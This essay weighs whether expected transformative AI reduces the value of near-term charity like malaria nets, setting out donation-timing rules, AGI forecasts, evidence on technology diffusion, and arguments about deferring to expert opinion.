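A forum user suggested helping the world's poorest people by investing the money meant for programs like GiveWell's, perhaps in AI stocks, and spending it on the same kinds of people within 25 years. If AI makes the economy boom, a middle-class American with a pension will own a small part of it, while a farmer in Guinea will own nothing. Access to the stock market might then be the most valuable thing the poor lack, and a large funder could invest for them.

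Saving works better as a replacement for cash transfers than for malaria nets. Ten households could receive $1,000 each today, or a hundred could if the money first grew tenfold. Some families would suffer from the delay, but many of them would still be alive to receive the money, whereas a child who dies of malaria in 2028 would not. As another user replied, anyone who expects AI to transform the world within 25 years should want as many people as possible to survive until it does.

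GiveWell rates giving people cash at about a third of the value of the weakest programs it would still fund. The investment therefore has to grow about threefold before handing it out as cash does as much good as funding one of those programs now, assuming cash will be worth as much to the recipients as it is today. That takes about 22 years at 5% a year. If there is only a 50% chance that the payout happens, the money must grow about sixfold.

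With tenfold returns, the proposal could still do more good than giving now. But it also assumes that the poor will stay poor through the boom, and that foreign donors will be able to collect their profits and send money to the poor. A funder would have to be fairly confident of both to let preventable deaths continue in the meantime.

### Spreading gifts over an uncertain timeline

Dickens had a practical reason to work on the question. He earned a lot of money at a technology startup and put much of it in a donor-advised fund, which may hold most of what he will ever give. He assumes that his money won't matter after the singularity, his word for the point at which AI transforms everything. The benefits of early gifts can compound, while later gifts benefit from better information. He doesn't know which advantage is larger, so he wants to give the same amount every year until the singularity.

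If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year. If it were ten years away, he would give 10%. With even odds between the two, he puts half his money into each plan. For the first five years he gives half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15% a year. After that, only the ten-year plan has money left, so he gives 5% a year.

For the donor, that means giving $1,500 a year for five years and then $500 a year for five more. If the singularity comes after five years, she will have given $7,500 and the remaining $2,500 will be lost. If it takes ten, she will have given all $10,000.

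The same rule works for any timeline. The share to give in year t is

p(t)/t + p(t+1)/(t+1) + p(t+2)/(t+2) + …

where p(t) is the probability that the singularity comes in year t. Take someone who puts 20% on the next three years, 40% on the seven after that and 40% on the following century, and spreads each part evenly over its years. With $10,000, this person would give about $1,940 in the first year, $1,280 in the second and $720 in the fourth, and about $6,900 over the first ten years.

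Dickens tried two smoother distributions with a median of seven years. Under both, he would give around 20% at first and less each year after. He recommends recalculating before every gift because each year without a singularity changes the odds.

His rule leaves out investment returns, which he thinks would hardly matter at 5% a year. It also ignores other donors. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, said his own giving depends significantly on his expectation that others will give more as they get richer and take AI more seriously.

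The rule accounts for how likely each timeline is, but not for how much money can achieve in it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends looking at both. Suppose a dollar does twice as much good if the singularity is ten years away as it does if the singularity is five years away. A simple way to account for this is to put two-thirds of the money on the ten-year plan. The donor would then give about 13% a year for five years and 7% a year for the next five, which isn't very different from the 15% and 5% without this adjustment.

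These schedules are much faster than the one some effective altruists used to favor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* warned that funders who spend just over 1% of their money a year could do up to 40% worse than with the best schedule.

How evenly the donor should spread her gifts over time depends on what she wants to fund. She may learn a great deal in the next few years about which AI projects are worth supporting, so holding some money back for them makes sense. She has much less to learn about malaria nets, which strong evidence already supports. She should buy the nets now unless she expects exceptional investment returns and a long period in which she can still use them.

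## How soon the transition may come and how long it may take to reach the poor

Most of the calculations so far have used a single date for the AI transition. But AI makes a malaria net unnecessary only once its benefits reach a child in a place like rural Niger, where most homes have no electricity. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it might change that child's life in 2030 or not until 2060. People who think nets are nearly worthless usually have an arrival date in mind and often don't mention the wait that follows.

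### When it may arrive

Forecasters seldom predict AI's effect on the whole world economy. Most of them predict AGI, and each group defines it differently.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked them in April and May 2026 when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a system has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it by 2050. The median superforecaster also saw an 80% chance and,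 on the same condition, expected it by 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by around 2057 and 60% by 2065.

About 1,800 people have answered Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on the prediction site Metaculus. In July 2026 their median forecast was November 2030. The question defines general AI by four tests, including one of robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the robotics requirement makes this definition too strict, but that it is also too loose because an AI could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

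The same review covers an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Their median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047. In January 2025, the heads of AI companies were predicting AGI within two to five years. They know the most about unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a target rather than a forecast. It reports that the company built an automated "research intern" on schedule and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

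The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted that AI would probably be able to replace a company's entire research staff in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

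| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines beat humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| Heads of AI companies | January 2025 | AGI, loosely defined | 2027–2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same panel's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
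| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | AI passes four tests, one of them in robotics | Median November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain some of the gap between these dates. When the 2023 survey asked researchers about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, their median answer was 2116 rather than 2047, although an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. A donor shouldn't take any such answer as accurate to within a few years. Selection matters too, because people who already think AI is important are more likely to forecast it on Metaculus or join a group like the AI Futures Project.

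### How the forecasts have moved

Forecast timelines have generally become much shorter since 2022. The researchers' median forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048, using a definition like the one on Metaculus. The superforecasters of 2026 think that if AGI comes this century, it will more likely than not arrive by about 2048.

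But the dates don't always get closer. In 2020 the Metaculus median was about fifty years away. By early 2025 it had moved to around 2031, but it then slipped to October 2033 before moving earlier again, to November 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved both ways. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because new models had beaten the forecasters' expectations.

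The group's November forecast depends heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

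This is important evidence, but outsiders can't check it, including donors who rely on it when they adopt the 2027 forecast. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

Some predictions from both camps can already be compared with measurements. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured one at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, by predicting progress that was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 75%, a development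 the scenario places two years away would take two years and eight months. That eight-month delay is fairly small compared with the twenty-year gap between the two camps.

### How many people expect it soon

The panel also forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity, the "technology of the century", is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10, so the top two levels come closest to transformative AI. Experts on average gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Both groups therefore put the chance of a transition by 2040 at about one in three.

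Most experts take the possibility seriously but don't think it is the most likely outcome. Among experts who answered both this survey and one in summer 2025, 53% now consider level 8 the most probable, up from 38%. The public expects less, and its average rating rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

These forecasts cover the whole world or the United States. Someone could give level 9 a high probability and still doubt that people in a village in Niger will notice its effects by 2040.

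### What the time-horizon results show

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI models a large set of mostly software tasks and times skilled humans on each one. A model's time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

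If that pace continued, AI would be able to handle a task that takes a human a working year, about 2,000 hours, after another 6.2 doublings, which would take 22 months and end in the autumn of 2028. Calculations like this are a large part of why some people have such short timelines.

The speed of the trend holds up well when others check it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times were systematically wrong. It is also somewhat unclear what a doubling means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that AI models have almost as little trouble with 30-minute tasks as with two-minute ones.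 Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check. A manager therefore can't hand it just any 27-hour job. Models do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving even on this kind of work, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones.

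Data from inside the AI companies point to a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish without human help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running its models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such figures with estimates based on METR's. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. He also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. He acknowledges the reply that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead.

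The slower growth affects the date more than the gap does. Suppose AI's horizon on real research is 2.7 hours, a tenth of METR's figure. It would still reach a working year by the autumn of 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, only a year later than with METR's full figure, but it would take until 2036 if it doubled once a year. So the donor could accept everything Naam found about today's models and still have a short timeline.

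### Between the laboratory and the village

None of these forecasts includes a date for the end of malaria. A cure has to be tested, approved, manufactured and delivered, and somebody has to fund each stage and a government has to allow it.

The malaria vaccine RTS,S took 37 years to get from the laboratory to routine use. Scientists created it in 1987 and spent two decades improving and testing it before the last large trial, from 2009 to 2014. The European regulator gave a favorable opinion in July 2015. The World Health Organization then wanted pilot programs to check whether the vaccine was safe in ordinary use and whether families would bring children back for all four doses. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began these in 2019. The organization recommended the vaccine in October 2021, and Cameroon started the first routine program outside the pilots in January 2024.

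AI could have shortened some of this, perhaps by finding a better formula in weeks or designing a vaccine that needed only one dose. But eight and a half years passed after the regulator's opinion, when the vaccine had already been through its trials. To save that time, AI would have had to make officials less cautious, or get donors and health ministries to find money faster.

HIV treatment shows how long people can wait for a medicine that already works. From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries, but they cost over $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350 a year. At the end of 2003, only about 400,000 people in poor and middle-income countries were receiving treatment, out of some six million who urgently needed it. In South Africa the president doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and Harvard researchers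 later estimated that his government's delays in providing the drugs led to more than 330,000 deaths.

### Why the spread could take a generation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products and rearrange their work around them. AI progress speeds up the first step most, while the third is slow because it depends on changes in habits, contracts, training and law.

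Narayanan and Kapoor's favorite precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came almost forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given each machine its own motor and redesigned buildings and jobs to suit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, with adoption slowest where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

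In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. If AI took that long to reach Niger, the benefits of a 2028 breakthrough would arrive there in 2073.

That average is a poor guide to a new technology, though, because the delays have shrunk. Countries took more than a century on average to adopt steamships, but less than twenty years to adopt mobile phones. Comin found a less hopeful trend in later work with Martí Mestieri. Poor countries now get new technologies sooner than they used to, but they use them less intensively than rich countries do. A technology can reach a country decades before it reaches people in its villages. Niger has had electricity for generations, but only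 about one person in five has it at home.

Defenders of near-term charity can make a strong case from this evidence even if they accept that AI will be brilliant by 2030, because people in Niger are still waiting for technologies from the 1880s.

### Why it could be much faster

People who expect rapid change reply that in all these examples, human beings had to spread the technology, by training electricians or writing applications to the regulator. Dickens's reply to the animal advocates applies here too, since a general intelligence could do both that work and the chemistry. And a company may not have to reorganize much to use an AI that can join a video call and do the job of a remote worker.

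Some recent technologies have also spread very quickly among poor people. Mobile phones were rare in Africa in the late 1990s, but in 2017 the Pew Research Center found that about eight in ten adults in six sub-Saharan countries owned one. Countries did not have to build landline networks first. ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users less than three years after its release. A good AI doctor could reach anyone with a phone, a charger and a signal, long before the government built a clinic nearby. It could tell a mother that her child's fever is probably malaria, but she would still need medicine to treat it.

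Medicine can also move faster. R21, the second malaria vaccine, won its first approval in Ghana in April 2023, and Côte d'Ivoire was giving it to infants fifteen months later, in July 2024. The first vaccine, RTS,S, had opened the way. Scientists developed, tested and won authorization for the first Covid vaccines in less than a year, because governments paid for everything at once and trials ran side by side. But a year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An emergency can greatly shorten invention, trials and approval and still leave the poor waiting longest.

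In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says he thinks powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, which he calls a "compressed 21st century". He allows for slow experiments and trials, but expects better drugs to need fewer of them because large effects show up quickly. He is less sure that AI can overcome poverty than that it can invent things, because poverty depends so much on human institutions.

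The other route is economic growth. If AI made the world economy grow by 20% a year, it would be about six times as large after ten years. If incomes grew at the same rate everywhere, someone who lives on $2 a day would then have about $12 a day. If they didn't, rich countries could easily share their gains. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty would cost $800 billion, or about 0.7% of today's world economy of roughly $110 trillion. After ten years of 20% growth, it would cost about 0.1% of the world economy.

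That sum is less reassuring than it looks, because 0.7% is already a small share and the world doesn't pay it now. Growth would make giving more affordable, but a donor who expects growth to end poverty also has to believe that people will become more willing to give, or that the poor will be able to take part in the new economy.

### What cheap meat might not settle

A malaria cure has an advantage over many other solutions because almost everyone offered it will want it. Ending factory farming depends much more on what people want.

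Even if AI makes cultivated meat as cheap as chicken, price alone may not be enough to end factory farming. In a survey experiment published in 2020, Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk asked about 1,800 Americans to choose between beef and its substitutes. With prices equal, 72% of those who picked a product chose farmed beef and 5% chose meat grown in a laboratory. Most would still have bought the farmed beef if the substitutes had cost half as much. The participants had never tasted cultivated meat, so a very good product might do better.

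Laws could also block cultivated meat. Italy banned its sale in 2023, and Florida and Alabama did so in 2024, before any cheap version existed. The technology that makes cultivated meat cheaper could also make ordinary chicken cheaper, through better feed, faster breeding and barns that need no workers, and the birds could end up in worse conditions.

The optimist's best reply is that these obstacles exist only while meat substitutes are slightly worse or slightly more expensive than meat. If they cost a tenth as much and tasted better, restaurants and food companies would switch first, and many customers would hardly notice. Companies could build many factories at once, so production might catch up with demand within a few years. Richer consumers could also afford meat from animals that had lived well. All of this is possible, but how quickly it happened would depend on taste, habit and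 legislation. Campaigners are already working on those, so funding them doesn't duplicate what an AI chemist will do later.

### Four futures for poor countries

When Coefficient Giving invited proposals in June 2026, Mousa described several ways that transformative AI could affect global health. Each would leave a different obstacle for charities to work on.

In the first scenario, AI produces decades of biomedical progress in a few years, as Amodei hopes. Approval and distribution then become the main constraint, especially for the poor. In the second, AI quickly reads the literature, picks targets and designs molecules, but laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing hardly speed up. There are then many promising drugs but too few places to test them.

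A donor who expects either of these can usefully fund preparation now. Trial sites in Africa take years to build, as does a health ministry's capacity to review new drugs. Coefficient Giving suggested funding both, along with rules for sharing AI-discovered medicines and early work on an institution like Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, to bring AI's benefits to the poor. Unlike most slow programs, these preparations become more valuable if AI arrives early.

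The third scenario is explosive growth, which could make it technically possible to end poverty quickly but would not guarantee that the gains are shared. In the fourth, AI makes poor countries poorer. Countries such as South Korea and Bangladesh grew by moving people from farms into factories that made cheap goods for export, and India and the Philippines also sold office services such as call centers. If rich countries can use robots to produce goods more cheaply at home and AI to answer the phones, they no longer need that labor, and foreign investment stops. The large young populations of Africa and South Asia, which economists had counted as an advantage, become a burden on governments that can no longer raise enough tax from wages to pay for clinics.

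This last possibility is the hardest to reconcile with the undercutting view, because in it transformative AI has arrived and the child in Niger is worse off than before. She still needs a net, her government is less able to buy one, and the donor's money does more good. Mousa wrote that poor and middle-income countries will probably be especially vulnerable to AI's harms and badly placed to share its benefits. Nobody knows how likely any of the four possibilities is, and Coefficient Giving doesn't expect its applicants to find out.

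### Adding the two delays

A donor can use one short calculation to combine her estimates of when transformative AI will arrive and how long it will then take to reach the poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives it a 40% chance of arriving in three years, 30% in ten, and 30% in thirty. She also gives it a 20% chance of changing life in rural Niger two years after it arrives, 50% after ten years, and 30% after thirty.

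The earliest possible date is 3 + 2 = 5 years from now, and its probability is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. Working through all nine combinations in the same way gives these results:

| Years from now | AI has arrived | It has changed life in the village |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 8% |
| 13 | 70% | 34% |
| 20 | 70% | 49% |
| 40 | 100% | 91% |

This donor sees a 70% chance of transformative AI within ten years, but on that timeline there is only an 8% chance that it will have reached the village by the time a net bought today wears out. For a program whose benefits begin in twenty years, the chance that AI will have reached the village by then is about half. The delay in AI's spread therefore most strengthens the case for charities that help quickly, which short timelines already threatened least. Supporters of a slow program still need to explain how AI will affect it.

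Extinction is an important exception to this calculation, because a superintelligence that kills everyone does so everywhere at about the same time, while a cure has to travel to the village. If 10% of arrivals end that way, the chance of extinction within five years is 4% (0.4 × 0.1), and the chance of a good or bad change reaching the village by then rises from 8% to about 11%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption gives little reassurance to someone whose main fear is extinction, unless she also accepts their view that slow adoption would give people time to keep control.

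The two delays may also be linked, since an AI that arrives in three years might be powerful enough to spread quickly. If it had a 50% chance of reaching the village within two more years, the 8% chance would rise to 20%. Even then, a net bought today would have an 80% chance of wearing out first.

### What to watch for

The donor should learn a lot over the next two years about when the transition will come. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers in 2027, and OpenAI is aiming for March 2028. If people are still choosing the experiments and fixing the agents' mistakes after both dates, she should lengthen her timeline. She should shorten it if the agents' success on long, messy tasks inside the companies starts to grow as fast as METR's time horizon, or if METR's staff begin to use the tests that AI designs for them.

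She won't learn much about the spread from news about AI models. A surge of AI-designed drugs entering trials, with approvals coming no faster than before, would fit the uneven scenario. If the time between a vaccine's first approval and its routine use in Africa fell from the fifteen months that R21 took to three or four, and other medicines followed, that would be much better evidence of a fast transition. For signs of the lost path to growth, she could watch employment in call centers and outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines. Coefficient Giving suggested a quarterly tracker of such jobs as one of the projects in its call.

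For animals, the useful sign would be what shoppers and legislators do wherever cultivated meat first becomes clearly cheaper than chicken. For malaria, it would be the number of children who die of it each year. About 600,000 people a year have been dying of malaria, most of them young children in Africa. Until that number starts to fall quickly, the benefits of AI will not have reached the families who need nets.

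## Acting on a forecast that most people reject

The donor with $10,000 may have to wait years to find out whether her timeline was right. Suppose she has read the arguments, followed the test results and concluded that there is an 80% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Most informed people disagree with her. The views of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and her bank, her doctor and her government are planning for a fairly ordinary 2036. She can't find a mistake in her reasoning, but she can't explain why so many capable people would have missed something this important.

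Her 80% is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case, such as how fast AI's time horizons are doubling. An outside view is based on how similar cases turned out, or how often similar forecasters were right. Technology has advanced at a fairly steady pace for a century, and people who predicted that the world was about to change completely have usually been wrong.

MacAskill used to lean on the outside view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled arguing that people alive today are unlikely to be living at the most important time in history. Since 2017 he has informally compared the outside view with the inside view, and he thinks the inside view has produced better predictions. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus cases seriously could see that normal life was about to stop. He also credits the inside view with forecasts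 about vaccines, solar power and AI. But he acknowledged that superforecasters don't share many of his views, and he wished he had run the comparison more formally. Without a list of predictions written in advance, he may remember the successes better than the failures.

### The case for deference

Deference means moving one's own probability toward other people's. The philosopher David Christensen gave a well-known example in 2007. Some friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One of them works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another, who is equally good at arithmetic, gets $45. She has no reason to assume that the mistake is her friend's, so she should now think $45 is about as likely as $43. Adam Elga, who defended much the same view that year, argued that if she favored her own answer every time, she would eventually conclude that she was the better calculator,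 with no evidence except their disagreements.

Gregory Lewis, whose estimate of the cost of reducing existential risk was the least favorable to AI work, defends a strong form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He imagines two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, looking at a tree. After sharing all their reasons, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. Adam may still find the leaf shapes convincing, but his 80% already takes them into account, so he would be counting them twice if he moved the average back toward his own figure.

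Averaging works better with more people. If their errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is typically about ten times closer to the truth than a single guess. If the others know more than the donor does, she should move more than halfway toward their view. Lewis compares an expert to an atomic clock and a layperson to a sundial, which adds no information about the time for someone who has seen the clock.

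On this view, she should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge. People who reject an expert consensus often point to the experts' biases or poor record, and Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" If politics biases economists, for instance, it probably biases amateurs too, and amateurs know less economics. Someone who thinks the experts have overlooked a piece of evidence can show it to them and see whether they change their minds.

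The economist Robin Hanson put a similar challenge to Yudkowsky. Most people with unusual views are wrong, so why should outsiders with little time believe this cause is different? In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he asks believers whether they would still predict AGI soon if they knew only how the matter looks from outside.

### Why the majority may be wrong

Yudkowsky answered the general case for deference in a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that people can often tell in advance where experts will fail, by asking whether anyone who could correct a mistake would gain by doing so. An amateur seldom finds a mispriced share, because professionals who spot one can make money from it. But Yudkowsky believed for years that the Bank of Japan was printing too little money, and nobody could get rich by making the bank change its policy. He also describes treating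 his wife's winter depression with 130 LED bulbs after a small light box hadn't helped. The bulbs seemed to work, although he knew of no study that had tried so much light.

The incentives in government planning for AI look more like those at the Bank of Japan than those in the stock market. A health minister who wrongly prepares for superintelligence will look foolish, but one who ignores it along with everybody else risks little. So the donor should treat health ministries' lack of preparation as only weak evidence against a short timeline.

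Experts may also give an opinion on a question they have hardly studied. Yudkowsky wrote that leading specialists in narrow AI judge the idea of an intelligence explosion "by snap judgment rather than detailed modular analysis". He compared them to the physicist Lord Kelvin, who dismissed flying machines as ridiculous while the Wright brothers were doing the calculations. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gives this some support. It put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the automation of every task, and people who had thought the matter through would probably not give such different dates.

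The outside view also requires choosing which cases count as similar. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a forum user who grouped the singularity with other beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. Hanson compares it instead with the arrival of farming and of industry, which both made economies grow much faster. Yudkowsky calls this dispute "reference class tennis" because each side can keep responding with a different class.

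Choosing whose opinions to count is just as hard. Thinking Complete's *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post prompted by Yudkowsky's book, starts with the case of someone who is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as the reader and shares the same basic assumptions. Few people who disagree about AI match each other that closely. They usually disagree about economics and politics too, so each may decide that the other is not an equal.

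Lewis admits this difficulty and gives two examples. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb thousands of times more powerful, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project knew it was possible. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God, probably in part because believers are more likely to choose that field. Staff at AI companies resemble both the physicists and the philosophers of religion. They have seen models that outsiders haven't, but people who expect AI to change everything are also more likely to take those jobs.

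Opinions within effective altruism are also hard to count as separate evidence, because they may not be independent. If a hundred people took their timelines from the same three reports, their average is little better evidence than the reports themselves. Lewis complained in 2017 that the movement praised independent thinking but deferred heavily to a few "thought leaders". The donor should therefore check where her 80% estimate came from. If she got most of it from podcasts, she is already deferring, and to a much smaller group than the one that disagrees with her.

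### The 2014 exchange

In early 2014, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser argued about these questions by email and later released an edited version. Muehlhauser was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky did research. Karnofsky, of GiveWell, defended people who gave to the Against Malaria Foundation instead.

Muehlhauser admitted that MIRI had given outsiders little reason to believe it. Few people can spend 5,000 hours studying AI, forecasting and moral philosophy, so they rely on quick tests, and he listed five:

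1. Do accomplished academics in AI or technology forecasting seem to agree with MIRI?
2. Do its researchers have normal credentials in the relevant fields?
3. Have even the best human thinkers shown that they can work out this kind of question?
4. Does MIRI submit its arguments to peer review?
5. Does it seem to know why accomplished academics disagree, and does it present their arguments fairly and show why its own position is better?

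He thought the answer to all five was mostly no. Outsiders therefore had little reason to believe Yudkowsky, who in turn had little reason to doubt his own models merely because academics who had barely studied the question disagreed with him. This produced a deadlock in which academics wouldn't examine the arguments closely until MIRI passed more of the tests, so MIRI couldn't find out what the academics might know.

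Karnofsky compared MIRI's case to a get-rich-quick scheme, which a sensible person rejects without finding the flaw, because such schemes usually fail and nobody she trusts endorses this one. He thought that if MIRI was right, it should have won over more impressive people by then, and the ones he had met through GiveWell thought its arguments were wrong. Yudkowsky replied that these people mostly didn't dispute that something dangerous was coming, but thought the world was better prepared for it than it was, because they underestimated how hard it would be to make AI safe.

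Karnofsky argued mainly that the right choice depends on what the person making it knows. If a good dentist who knew nothing about Africa wanted to spend a week doing whatever would benefit Africa most, Karnofsky would probably tell him to spend it working as a dentist. He applied the same reasoning to a full-time financial analyst with $10,000 to give that December. She may care about future generations as much as Yudkowsky does, but if she has two hours a year to choose a charity, she should support one she can understand.

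Yudkowsky had thought Karnofsky was making a different claim, that the charity with the best evidence of saving lives today would also happen to do the most for the distant future. He found that wildly unreasonable. When he understood the weaker claim, he called it "vastly more reasonable", though not necessarily true. He allowed that the best charity for the distant future might not be MIRI, and might never have heard of existential risk. But he still didn't believe the Against Malaria Foundation could be the best, and he thought a donor who cared about the distant future should keep looking.

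Yudkowsky also conceded a mistake of his own. In 2009 he had suspected that the American government's stimulus plan would achieve nothing, because economists' models seemed poor. By 2014 he thought that if the White House and the Federal Reserve had shared his doubts and given up, the country would have fallen into another Great Depression. He promised to be more careful about dismissing a whole discipline. He thought Karnofsky was making a similar error by saying that nobody knows enough to reduce the danger from AI. Karnofsky answered that he was talking about his own ignorance, not everybody's. If someone had offered Yudkowsky control of the Federal Reserve in 2009, he should have handed it back to its chairman, Ben Bernanke.

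The dentist example is persuasive about what to do in the coming week, but a dentist who cares about Africa can spend the next year learning about it. Karnofsky accepted this for himself. By the end of the exchange, he guessed that MIRI was "onto something important". He expected the best opportunity for a donor to look more like MIRI than like malaria nets, but he didn't know what that opportunity was, and he thought nets were better than a random guess. Muehlhauser predicted that after a thousand hours of study Karnofsky would agree that AI and engineered pandemics were the biggest dangers. Within a few years, Karnofsky had made both a priority at the foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

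### The five tests in 2026

Anyone can now apply Muehlhauser's tests to short timelines in general, and the answers are no longer mostly no.

Academics partly agree. Experts and superforecasters give roughly a one-in-three chance that AI will have transformed the world by 2040, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, have warned publicly about the danger. But a typical expert thinks a transition within ten years is unlikely. The second test is the easiest to pass, because many people with short timelines build the most advanced models for a living.

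Their employers are also spending heavily. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts big technology companies' investment in AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year and treats the spending as a sign that the predictions are sincere. The review adds that a company might spend as much without expecting AGI soon, because letting a competitor build it first would be catastrophic.

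The third test, about track records, is the hardest. Forecasters have made many short-range predictions about AI and checked them. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted somewhat slower progress, but neither did badly. Still, someone who accurately predicts AI's test scores for next year may be wrong about when AI will transform the economy, and nobody has a record of predicting that.

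Only some of the work on AI timelines is peer reviewed. Journals publish surveys and studies of AI progress, but the people with the shortest timelines mostly publish on their own websites. The answer to the fifth test has improved the most. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who expect AI to transform the world soon, have publicly graded their own predictions. They have also written an article with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a slow transition, about what the two camps agree on.

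So Hanson's question has a better answer now than it did in 2014. An outsider who knew only these signs would take a short timeline seriously, but she would have no reason to give it a probability as high as 80%.

### How much deference changes the gift

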